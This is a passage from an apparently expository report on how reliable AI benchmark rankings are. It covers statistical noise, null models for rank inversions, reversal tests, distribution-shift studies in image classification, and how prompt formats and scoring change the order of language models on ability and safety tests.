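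Adding unlimited similar tasks to any of these nine tests would have raised the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. But spreading the same number of tasks over all nine tests raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were already reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. So a large test can show that model A beats model B in one setup without showing whether A is better in others.

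### Why a count of inversions proves little

Researchers often support the claim that the safest model depends on context by counting inversions, which are cases where two models change order between contexts. But noise also produces inversions, so the count needs to be compared with the count from a null model. This is a simulation with the same number of models and items as the real data, but with a true ranking that doesn't depend on context. If the simulation produces as many inversions as the real data, the count is not evidence that the ranking depends on context.

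In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) built such a simulation for 16 jailbreak attacks. Each attack's true success rate was the same for every model, so no model was safer than any other, and each result came from 139 simulated attempts. Even so, 99.2% of pairs inverted on at least one attack. When two models are equal, which one does better on a given attack is close to a coin toss, and 16 tosses almost never all come out the same way. In the real data, only 43.8% of pairs inverted.

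The simulation shows that many inversions can arise without any real difference between models, but it doesn't show how many of the observed inversions were due to chance. It made every pair a tie, whereas real models differ in overall safety, and a model with a large lead will rarely fall behind by chance. This alone could explain why the observed count was lower than the simulated one.

Bhatti and Vaddina therefore recommend a second null model that keeps the overall differences. It gives each model m a level of vulnerability uₘ and each attack a a strength vₐ, and combines them by addition:

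log(p / (1 − p)) = c + uₘ + vₐ,

where p is the attack's chance of success and c is a constant. Because vₐ is the same for all models, the true order of the models is the same for every attack. Any inversion in this simulation must be noise. The researchers then measured what share of the variation in the real results does not fit this pattern, a quantity called the interaction, and compared it with the share that noise alone produces.

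For HarmBench, the observed share was 0.185 and the simulation produced about 0.065, so the models differ in which attacks they resist. For SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, the observed share was 0.2025, but noise accounted for 84% of it. The observed shares are similar, and only a comparison with the null model shows that the evidence for an interaction is much stronger for HarmBench. Even a real interaction does not establish a reversal. Model A might be 10 points safer than model B against one attack and 2 points safer against another, so that the gap changes but A is safer against both.

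### A test for a real reversal

To show that a particular pair has reversed, an evaluator needs a clear order in both conditions. The following procedure checks for one.

1. Choose the two models and the two conditions before looking at the results, or use fresh items to test a reversal that earlier results suggested.
2. In each condition, run both models on the same items. If their answers vary from run to run, run each item several times and average the marks.
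3. Subtract A's mark for harm from B's on every item. The average is the gap, and the spread of the differences gives its standard error.
4. Calculate a 95% interval for the gap in each condition. Call it a reversal only if one interval lies entirely above zero and the other entirely below.

The table applies this to the invented example. For two test sizes, it shows what an evaluator could conclude if the measured gaps equaled those calculated earlier. The correlation between the models' failures is again 0.3.

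| Items in each condition | Gap at 10% agent tasks | Gap at 40% agent tasks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1.5 (−0.7 to +3.7) | −3.0 (−5.8 to −0.2) | B is safer at 40%; the order at 10% is unknown |
| 2,000 | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) | −3.0 (−4.4 to −1.6) | The order reverses |

With 500 items, the models swap places on the leaderboard, but the evaluator cannot rule out that B was safer all along. The evidence that the gap changed is already good, because the change of −4.5 points has an interval from −8.0 to −1.0 if the two sets of items are independent. A buyer who expects 40% agent tasks can prefer B based on the second column of gaps alone, whether or not the order reversed.

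Requiring both intervals to exclude zero limits the chance of declaring a false reversal to at most about 2.5%, because the evaluator would have to get the direction of the gap wrong in at least one condition. But the test will miss some real reversals when the gaps are small.

An evaluator who searches a whole leaderboard for reversals needs a stricter test. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a simple correction divides the permitted error of 5% by 66. This widens each interval from ±1.96 to about ±3.37 standard errors and requires about 2.3 times as many items to detect the same gap.

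The intervals also become unreliable when harmful responses are very rare, as they are for the best models on many safety tests. An evaluator can then use an exact version of McNemar's test, which Kotawala also discusses. It uses only the items on which exactly one of the two models gave a harmful response. If the models are equally safe, each of these items is equally likely to count against either one. With five such items, the probability that all count against the same model by chance is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. With six, it is about 3%. The test therefore cannot detect a difference at the 5% level if the models differ on fewer than six items, however many items both handled safely.

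## Whether the order carries over to new domains

If a test is large enough to show that model A's lead over model B is more than noise, A should also lead on further requests of the same kind. Most buyers need a stronger conclusion, because their product will face other subjects and other users. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step from one test to other problems an extrapolation inference, and a large random sample of test items does not justify it. The best evidence that rankings often carry over comes from image recognition, where researchers have compared hundreds of models on pairs of datasets. The evidence from language models and agents is less consistent.

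### Rebuilt image tests

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labeled photographs, and for about a decade researchers ranked image classifiers by their accuracy on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by taking photos from the same sources and following the original labeling instructions. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

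The order of the models hardly changed. With accuracies in percent, the new scores lay close to these lines:

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so a lead of one point on the original test typically grew to 1.11 or 1.69 points. ResNet-152 was 21st among the ImageNet models on both tests, and AlexNet was 64th on both. The original leader dropped to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but they were only 0.4 points apart on the original test and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

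In this study, the models' accuracies fell but their ranks mostly held. Later papers sometimes cite it for the opposite result. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, for example, Patel and colleagues cite it as showing that "ranks fall under modest distributional shift".

Recht and colleagues tested whether years of tuning against the same test images had inflated models' scores. On fresh images, the newest models' scores fell the least. If tuning had inflated the scores, theirs should have fallen the most, because they came after the most tuning. The researchers attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

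### One line for many models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, measured each model's accuracy on unseen cases from its training source and on cases from other sources, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on cases from other sources that a straight line accounts for.

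| First test | Second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
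| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines are straight only after the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform keeps models in order, so a rising line still means that a model that does better on one test usually does better on the other.

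Models with similar scores can swap order even when R² is high. These experiments include very weak models alongside strong ones, and that wide range raises R² for any given amount of scatter. If the new scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, models typically lie 0.6 points from the line at an R² of 0.996 and 2.2 points from it at 0.95. Two models half a point apart could easily swap in either case, but two models five points apart would almost never swap at 0.996.

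Miller and colleagues also give a simple theoretical setting in which such a line must appear.

1. Each case has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d numerical features. The features scatter normally around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the features by its weights θ, adds them up and answers with the sign of the total.
2. Its accuracy depends only on how well its weights line up with μ, the direction that separates the two classes: Φ⁻¹(acc) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).
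3. In the new domain, the separating direction becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The new accuracy is then Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ/‖θ‖.
4. The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second varies between classifiers, but with many features a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

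If α/γ is 0.7, classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 95% score about 81.5% and 87.5% in the new domain, so they stay in the same order. If β/γσ is 0.5 and there are 100,000 features, there is a 95% probability that the second term moves the better classifier's score by less than 0.1 percentage points. With 100 features, it could move the score by about 3 percentage points.

This reasoning requires Δ to be independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of change. People who search for jailbreaks do roughly that, because they keep whichever rewording works on the model they are attacking. So the theory gives little reason to expect an order measured on ordinary requests to hold under attack.

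The pattern of the noise matters too. When Miller and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

Models with different training histories can also follow different lines. On the wildlife photos, the relationship between old and new accuracy was different for networks pretrained on ImageNet than for networks trained only on wildlife photos. Such a difference can reverse the order of two models even if each kind of model has a perfectly straight line. Suppose that on the probit scale A's kind of model loses 0.3 in the new domain and B's kind loses 0.1. If A scores 90% and B scores 88% on the test, A will score about 83.7% in the new domain and B about 85.9%.

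### A deliberately different dataset

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) tested a far larger change. Its dataset matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but its classes are arbitrary and absent from ImageNet. Software selected web images by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. The best network reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

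The researchers retrained six well-known network designs, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, giving each the same tuning budget. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements from one to the next. Six designs can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

Salaudeen and Hardt argue that rankings are better than accuracy for judging whether a result carries over. Replacing some of a test's labels with random ones would change every model's accuracy, but the test would still measure the same thing.

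But their result is about network designs, and each network learned the new task from new training data. A company that buys a finished language model and uses it in an unfamiliar domain does not retrain it from scratch. The six designs also spanned a decade of progress, so the gaps between them were wider than those between current competitors.

### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumors in tissue slides from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, the level of chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Much of the difference between hospitals came from how they stained and imaged the tissue. Test scores from the familiar hospitals would have given a new hospital almost no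 help in choosing among these models.

On the same dataset, Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between models' scores on the familiar hospitals and their scores on the new one. They started with ten versions of one network, each pretrained from a different random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each version with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave ten groups of 100 models. The inverse correlation appeared in nearly all of the groups, but it was faint because the familiar scores differed little. It became obvious when the researchers also trained models to rely on different features from one another. They found inverse correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

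Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and pooled all ten groups in one plot, which then showed a vertical band of models with similar scores on familiar data and very different scores on new data. But their experiment compares versions of one network, some of them deliberately diversified, so it applies most directly to developers who use a test score to decide which version of a model to release, and less to buyers who compare independently built products.

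Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that turn the correlation negative. They trained more than 400 networks to recognize objects in satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue. With clean labels, accuracy on the original and the new images rose together. They then corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every corrupted label, those with higher accuracy on the original images had lower accuracy on the new ones. Among networks that did not fit them all, the correlation stayed positive but was weaker than with clean labels.

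The inverse correlation required both the misleading cue and a complete fit to the noisy labels. To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the image's content. Each detail may have little effect, but many together can change the answer. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and the new domain lowers each feature by 0.5 on average. The classifier's score then falls by 5, which is enough to reverse a correct answer that had a margin of 1. With ten such features, the score would fall by only 0.5 and the answer would stay correct.

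More training data doesn't always help. In a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger datasets with noisy labels raised accuracy on familiar cases but lowered it on shifted ones, because the model had more wrong labels to memorize. The noise in the satellite experiment was extreme, though, and in an experiment with colored digits, the correlation stayed positive at lower noise levels.

The order can also reverse over only part of the accuracy range. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models per dataset on data with a majority group and a minority group, typically 90% and 10%, and tested them on an equal mix. Plotting accuracy on the majority against accuracy on the minority gave a curve, which bent more when the training data contained a misleading cue. In part of the range, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the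 minority.

The change of mix can then reverse a ranking, as in the earlier example with agent tasks. If A is 1 point more accurate than B on the majority and 2 points less accurate on the minority, A leads by 0.7 points on the original mix and trails by 0.5 points on the equal mix.

### A check that needs no labels

To check whether a new domain follows a line, an evaluator normally needs correct answers for that domain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a substitute that uses only the models' answers.

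1. Run several neural networks on the original test and on unlabeled cases from the new domain.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate the share of cases on which they give the same answer, separately for the two sets.
3. Put these agreement rates on the probit scale and plot the new rates against the original ones.
4. If the points lie close to a straight line, expect the accuracies to lie close to nearly the same line. If the points scatter, don't rely on the original order.

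On the satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. For a model with 60% accuracy on the original test, the agreement line predicts 54.8% in the new domain and the accuracy line predicts 53.1%. Wherever agreement formed a line, the method's predictions were off by 2 points or less on average. On Camelyon17, R² was only 0.226 for agreement and 0.263 for accuracy, so a new hospital using the check would have seen that it should not rely on the ranking.

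The agreement and accuracy lines match only for neural networks. With other classifiers, such as random forests, agreement can form a line with a different slope from the accuracy line. Liang and colleagues also found that predictions based on agreement were systematically too high when the training data contained misleading cues. Models that depend on the same cue often make the same mistake, which raises their agreement without raising their accuracy.

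Even when the check works, it can't show that a particular pair of models will swap places, because a rising line always predicts a higher score in the new domain for the model that did better on the test. So the check is best used to decide whether to trust the test order at all. To apply it to chatbots, an evaluator would also have to decide when two open-ended answers count as the same.

### Language models with unequal preparation

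In most of the image experiments, every model learned the task from the same training set. Language model developers choose their own training data, and some models have been trained much more than others on questions like those in a given test.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared the rankings of 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of language, reasoning, science, mathematics or medicine. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52. If there were no ties, about 24% of model pairs were in opposite orders on two benchmarks, on average.

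Model rankings differed even between benchmarks on the same subject. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55, so roughly 22% of model pairs had opposite orders on the two. Sampling noise accounts for some of these differences, but comparisons of individual benchmarks showed changes of rank too large for noise to explain.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on each benchmark's training examples before testing it on that benchmark. Each model got five passes through the same data, and they kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. Average tau rose to 0.76, which corresponds to about 12% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the tau for mathematics rose to 0.84.

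Unequal preparation can make models rank differently across subjects, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after equal fine-tuning, model A would score 80% and model B 76% in both mathematics and medicine. B's developer has already trained it on many mathematics questions, so as released it scores only 2 points below its fine-tuned level in that subject, while A scores 10 points below its own. In medicine, A has had the extra training, so A scores 2 points below its fine-tuned level and B scores 10 below. As released, B therefore leads 74% to 70% in mathematics, and A leads 78% to 66% in medicine. Fine-tuning both models on both subjects removes the differences in preparation and leaves A ahead by 4 points in each.

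Fine-tuning might instead have made the rankings agree by erasing real differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence against this when they measured how well each model predicted the words of texts from 2025, published after all the models were released. For models without instruction tuning, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings afterward (average tau of 0.78), so the order existed before fine-tuning. The same did not hold for instruction-tuned models, which include most chat products.

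Someone who plans to fine-tune a model can use this result directly, because a ranking after equal fine-tuning is a better guide to which model to start from. Models deployed as released still differ in how well their training prepared them for each domain. If B answers medical questions better because its developer trained it on them, B is the better choice for those questions, even if A would overtake it after fine-tuning. The relevant figure for choosing a model to deploy as released is 0.52. It comes from ability tests on fairly small models, so it shows how often rankings conflict between domains but does not directly estimate this for safety.

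### Agents ranked on eleven tasks

Agent rankings have more ways to change, because an agent has to plan, call tools and recover from errors. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a competition with 149 registered teams. The agents handled industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding which faults in a cooling unit a given sensor can detect. All teams used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. In the planning track they changed the instructions for making a plan, and in the execution track they changed the code that carried it out. The competition therefore ranked what teams built around the model, so it offers only indirect evidence about rankings of models.

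Teams could see their scores on 11 development tasks. The organizers then took each team's best entry and ran it on 11 hidden tasks.

| Track | Entries | Mean public score | Mean hidden score | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0 | 42.7 | 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.87 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.6 | 53.2 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

On the planning track, the average score fell by more than 11 points, but much of the ranking stayed the same. On the execution track, the average hardly changed, but the public ranking did not visibly help predict the hidden one. A buyer who checked only whether average scores had held up would have trusted the public ranking for execution, where it was less reliable.

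Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance, which is stronger than 13 entries can support. A simple approximation for the interval around a correlation r from n entries is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3)).

It gives almost the same intervals as the table. The execution results are evidence against a strong positive correlation, but they are compatible with a moderate negative correlation, no correlation, or a moderate positive one. For an observed correlation of 0.5, narrowing the interval to about ±0.2 would require around 56 entries.

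The scores were also coarse. Each task was worth 9.1 points, and the 13 execution entries had only five distinct public scores. The public leader in execution solved 8 of 11 public tasks and 5 of 11 hidden ones, while two other teams solved 5 public tasks and 7 hidden ones. An agent with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 15 points on 11 tasks, so chance could produce much of these differences. Noise also pulls correlations toward zero. If half of the variation in each set of scores is noise, two tests that would correlate perfectly with unlimited tasks will show a correlation of about 0.5.

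It is also unclear how different the hidden tasks were from the development tasks. The main text describes the hidden tasks as coming from unseen classes of equipment, but the appendix pairs each with a similar development task. In one pair, one task is to retrieve the metadata of Chiller 6 and the other is to retrieve that of Chiller 3. The competition is therefore better evidence of how unreliable a ranking from 11 tasks is than of how rankings change when the domain changes greatly.

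*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Patel and colleagues, reports that a broader comparison, Bandel and colleagues' *General Agent Evaluation* (2026), found a wider range of rank correlations, from 0.32 to 0.85, between six agent benchmarks. Six benchmarks make 15 pairs, and the lowest and highest of 15 estimates will be far apart even if every pair has the same true correlation. If that correlation were 0.65, each estimate came from 15 systems, and the estimates were independent, chance alone would typically spread them from about 0.27 to 0.86. The reported range fits benchmarks that agree moderately well, and by itself it doesn't show that some pairs agree better than others.

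Rankings are more stable when the tasks come from a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used subsets of tasks to predict results on eight agent benchmarks. In one analysis of Online-Mind2Web, the predicted scores were less accurate than assigning every agent the average score, yet the predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.90. An evaluator could save money by running fewer tasks and still get nearly the same order on that benchmark, but the result does not show that the order would hold on another benchmark.

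### Predictive validity as a criterion

Patel and colleagues propose judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity and measuring it under three increasingly severe changes. The mildest splits a benchmark's tasks at random and compares the rankings from the two parts. A more realistic change leaves out one type of equipment at a time, so that a ranking from chillers and compressors, for example, is used to predict one for hydraulic pumps. The most severe rewords the tasks, renames equipment, shifts dates or adds irrelevant details without changing what the agent has to do.

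Because the two parts of the random split are so alike, high agreement between them is only weak evidence that the order carries over to new domains, but low agreement is a serious warning. Patel and colleagues say their case against ordinary leaderboards holds only if the Spearman correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. They have published the plan but have not yet run the experiment at scale. None of the three tests uses outcomes from real deployments.

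Even a Spearman correlation of 0.85 leaves considerable room for a wrong choice. If scores follow a normal distribution, it corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.66, so roughly 17% of pairs of models still change order. At 0.69, the correlation from the planning track, about 25% do.

Patel and colleagues also suggest scoring each agent by its average performance minus penalties for uneven results across tasks and for changes in its rank between domains. The second penalty is odd because an agent that moves from fifth place to first in a new domain loses as many points as one that falls from first to fifth. A buyer who knows the domain of use would do better to look at performance in that domain.

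### When to expect a stable order

Models are most likely to keep their order when the new cases repeat the same task, the models learned from similar data, and one model's lead over another is large compared with the scatter around the line. The rebuilt image tests met the first two conditions, and most of the models tested were far enough apart to meet the third. A company that moves from one sample of routine customer questions to another is in a similar position if its candidate models had comparable training.

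Moving to a new subject is riskier. In Zhang and colleagues' data, two randomly chosen models ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks about a quarter of the time. That average includes pairs with wide and narrow gaps, so the risk is higher for two close competitors and lower for a strong model against a weak one. The risk is also higher if one model depends on a cue that the new domain lacks, as happened with the tissue slides and the satellite images. Neither the image results nor the theory behind them gives reason to expect the order to hold against an adversary who adapts to the chosen model.

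Comparing the two leading candidates directly on requests from the new domain is often the safeguard that takes the least work. If the differences vary as much as in the earlier example of 500 test items, about 190 labeled requests are enough to detect a 5-point gap with 80% probability. That is far fewer than it would take to estimate how well a whole leaderboard carries over, and the result applies directly to the two models the buyer is considering.

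## How prompt format and scoring change the order

Even when the requests come from the right domain, an evaluator has to choose how to format them and how to score the replies. Premise 3 is that another reasonable harness would also put A ahead. Researchers can test this by changing only the harness and keeping the models and questions fixed. Most who have done so used multiple-choice tests of ability, where an answer key gives the right option.

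### How a harness can favor one model

When a model is unsure, it tends to choose a particular position or label, which varies from model to model. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, measured this by moving the correct answer to the same position in all 14,042 MMLU questions. With every correct answer at A, Llama2-7b's accuracy rose from 42% to 66%, which moved it from last of 11 models to first, narrowly ahead of Yi-34b. With every correct answer at D, it scored 23%. The chat version did best at B and scored only 31% at A. A real test with slightly more correct answers at A than at other positions would give Llama2-7b a smaller advantage of the same kind.

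Answer labels can favor a model that was trained on questions in the usual style. Yi-6b dropped from third place to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the letters A to D, and also when a different scoring method was used. Alzahrani and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to the test's usual style, but they could not check because its training data is not public. Solved examples in the prompt can reduce such differences because they show every model the expected form of the reply.

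The scoring method can favor one model over another. If a program searches a written reply for a letter, a model that starts with an explanation can lose marks for correct answers. If the program instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, the result depends partly on how common each option's wording is. A model may assign a high probability to the correct answer "car" but a low one to "automobile", the wording on the list.

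In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's probabilities for the text of each option are compared. Another version of likelihood scoring lists all the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of their letters. Which version a test usually uses depends partly on history. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports that the first researchers to test a language model with likelihood scoring on ARC, a set of school science questions, used the cloze version, while MMLU's usual format has lettered options.

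### Shuffled answers in 2024

Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the answer options in three MMLU subjects, after editing the questions so that no option referred to another. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6b fell from third to ninth, and Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.564, with 12 of the 55 pairs in opposite order. (The paper's text describes a version of tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but its accuracy figures give 0.564 as the ordinary tau.)

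This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The three subjects have only about 300 questions, and after the shuffle the models scored between 24% and 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models that guess on many questions will change places after any shuffle. The experiments on all of MMLU are more convincing, and in those some format changes moved models by up to eight places.

Other changes hardly affected the order. Removing the subject's name from the instructions, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left the agreement between rankings above 0.9.

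### The same questions under 26 settings

Parupudi tested combinations of such choices on 12 newer open-weight chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 3,679 questions from ARC, MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. In 24 of the 26 configurations, the model writes a reply to a prompt combining one of four formats with one of six option orders. The other two use cloze scoring. The reference configuration uses plain letters, the original option order and a written reply.

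| Format | Configurations | First places | Winner's accuracy | Winner's lead, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 6 | Gemma 4 31B: 6 | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma 4 31B: 6 | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Digits | 6 | Qwen3 14B: 6 | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Letters, with an instruction to read carefully | 6 | Gemma 4 31B: 4; Qwen3 14B: 2 | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Cloze | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B: 1; Mixtral 8x7B: 1 | 61% | 1–3 |

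Gemma 4 31B took 16 of the 26 first places, by a median margin of 181.5 questions. Qwen3 14B took eight, by a median margin of 98.5, and two other models took one each. The change in order between Gemma and Qwen is a real reversal by the test used earlier. With plain letters and the options in their original order, Gemma led Qwen by 8 percentage points. With digits, it trailed by at least 2.5 points under every option order. The standard error of such a gap is about 1 point if the correlation between the two models' results is 0.3.

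Mixtral 8x7B ranked 11th under the reference settings and first under one of the cloze settings. It won by only three questions and would not have come first without TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Its rise to the top group under two cloze settings is still striking, because Gemma 4 31B fell to ninth and tenth under the same two. Across all configurations, tau with the reference ranking averaged 0.42, so about 29% of pairs of models changed order.

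The scoring method affected the most answers. On average, the models answered 75% of questions correctly under the reference settings. They answered 60% correctly under every one of the six option orders, 40% under every one of the four prompt formats, and 31% under the written reply and both cloze settings. The result is stronger because scoring had the fewest settings, and so the fewest chances to change an answer. But cloze scoring also leaves the options out of the prompt, so this comparison changes the task as well as the scoring. The labels, not the scoring method, determined which of the two main winners came first.

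Models may have lost some marks because the program could not read their replies. It allowed eight tokens, each a word or part of a word, looked for a single letter or digit, and marked the answer wrong if it found none. Parupudi recorded how often this happened but left separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to later work. Qwen3 14B may therefore have won with digits partly because it replied in the required form more often. That would be an advantage in a product where software reads the digit, but not in one where a person reads the reply.

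### Does the format create the order?

Parupudi makes a stronger claim, that the harness "manufactures" the order of neighboring models. A model's answer is stable if it is right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and fragile otherwise. Depending on the pair, neighboring models both gave stable answers to only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions. On those questions, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on one question, and two had differences that canceled out. Questions with fragile answers accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbors.

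A real difference in ability would produce the same pattern. Suppose model A has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly under any configuration, model B has a 70% chance, and all answers are independent. A would get only about 11 of the 3,679 questions right under all 26 configurations (0.8²⁶ is 0.3%), and B would probably get none right under all 26. Practically the whole 10-point gap would come from fragile questions. In real data, the stable questions are mostly very easy or very hard for both models, so neighbors are likely to agree on them whichever is better.

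Parupudi also reports how many configurations reverse each pair, which is a better guide. Mixtral 8x7B did not score below Llama 3.2 3B under any of the 26 configurations, although fragile questions accounted for the entire gap between them. The order of Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B did depend on the harness, since Gemma ranked one place above Qwen3 under the reference settings but scored below it under 21 others.

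Cloze scoring may also not be a reasonable setting for these models. Their developers trained them to write replies to instructions, and the probability of a bare phrase after "Answer:" may be a poor guide to how they do that. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses likelihood scoring only for models without instruction tuning and has the others write an answer. Dropping the two cloze settings from the grid would leave two winners instead of four, and Mixtral would no longer reach first place, but the reversal between letters and digits would remain.

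### When a judge reads the answers

If rigid scoring causes much of the instability, reading the replies more carefully should reduce it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 prompts. Under likelihood scoring on ARC's harder questions, switching the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four open-weight models. When a judge instead compared each written reply with the correct answer, the average Spearman correlation between the four models' rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

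A judge isn't always necessary. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognizes equivalent formulas gave the same correlation as the judge, 0.96 across seven models.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring. This conclusion fits the easier tests best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using the judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. On hard questions, the prompt can change the answer itself. When human graders checked one model's answers to 50 of the GPQA Diamond questions, all 12 prompts led to the same verdict on only 52% of them.

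Typos and rewording can also change a model's answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray characters and rewordings to six multiple-choice tests. For each kind of change, they measured how far the score fell from the clean questions to the worst version. Typos and spacing errors lowered the score of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by an average of 9.3 points, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5. Rewording lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude's by 0.4. If GPT-5 led Claude by 3 points on the clean questions, an unfavorable rewording could put it behind.

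Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between nearly equal models, so the share of real reversals is probably lower. Rewording alone often has little effect. It barely affected most of the open-weight models in *Brittlebench*, and *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found that rewording left ranks highly stable on MMLU, though less so on another test.

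### Three models in every possible order

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open-weight models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five tests closer to safety, which covered truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. They varied the prompt template, the number of solved examples, the randomness of the replies and the scoring method, which gave 612 combinations of model, test and settings.

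To summarize how often a pair of models changes order, Li and colleagues define a flip rate. Let C be the list of settings and |C| its length. N₊ is the number of settings in which A scores higher than B, and N₋ the number in which B scores higher. Then

flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|.

The flip rate for two models is the share of settings in which the model that leads less often comes out ahead. If A leads in 30 of 48 settings, B leads in 17 and they tie in one, the flip rate is 17/48, or 0.35. It cannot exceed 0.5. The table gives the highest rate for any pair on each test. Three models can be ranked in six orders, and the last two columns show how many of those orders occurred. The conventional settings exclude the most random replies and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

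| Test | Subject | Settings | Highest flip rate | Orders, all settings | Orders, conventional settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 0.479 | 5 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 0.438 | 4 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 0.354 | 5 | 4 |
| XSTest | Excessive refusal | 48 | 0.292 | 6 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 0.250 | 3 | 2 |

On XSTest, someone could get any of the six possible orders of these models by choosing the settings, and five of them with conventional settings. Written replies alone produced all six. On TruthfulQA, the scoring method mattered more. Likelihood scoring gave the same order in all 12 settings, while the highest flip rate was 0.361 with written replies and 0.479 with both methods.

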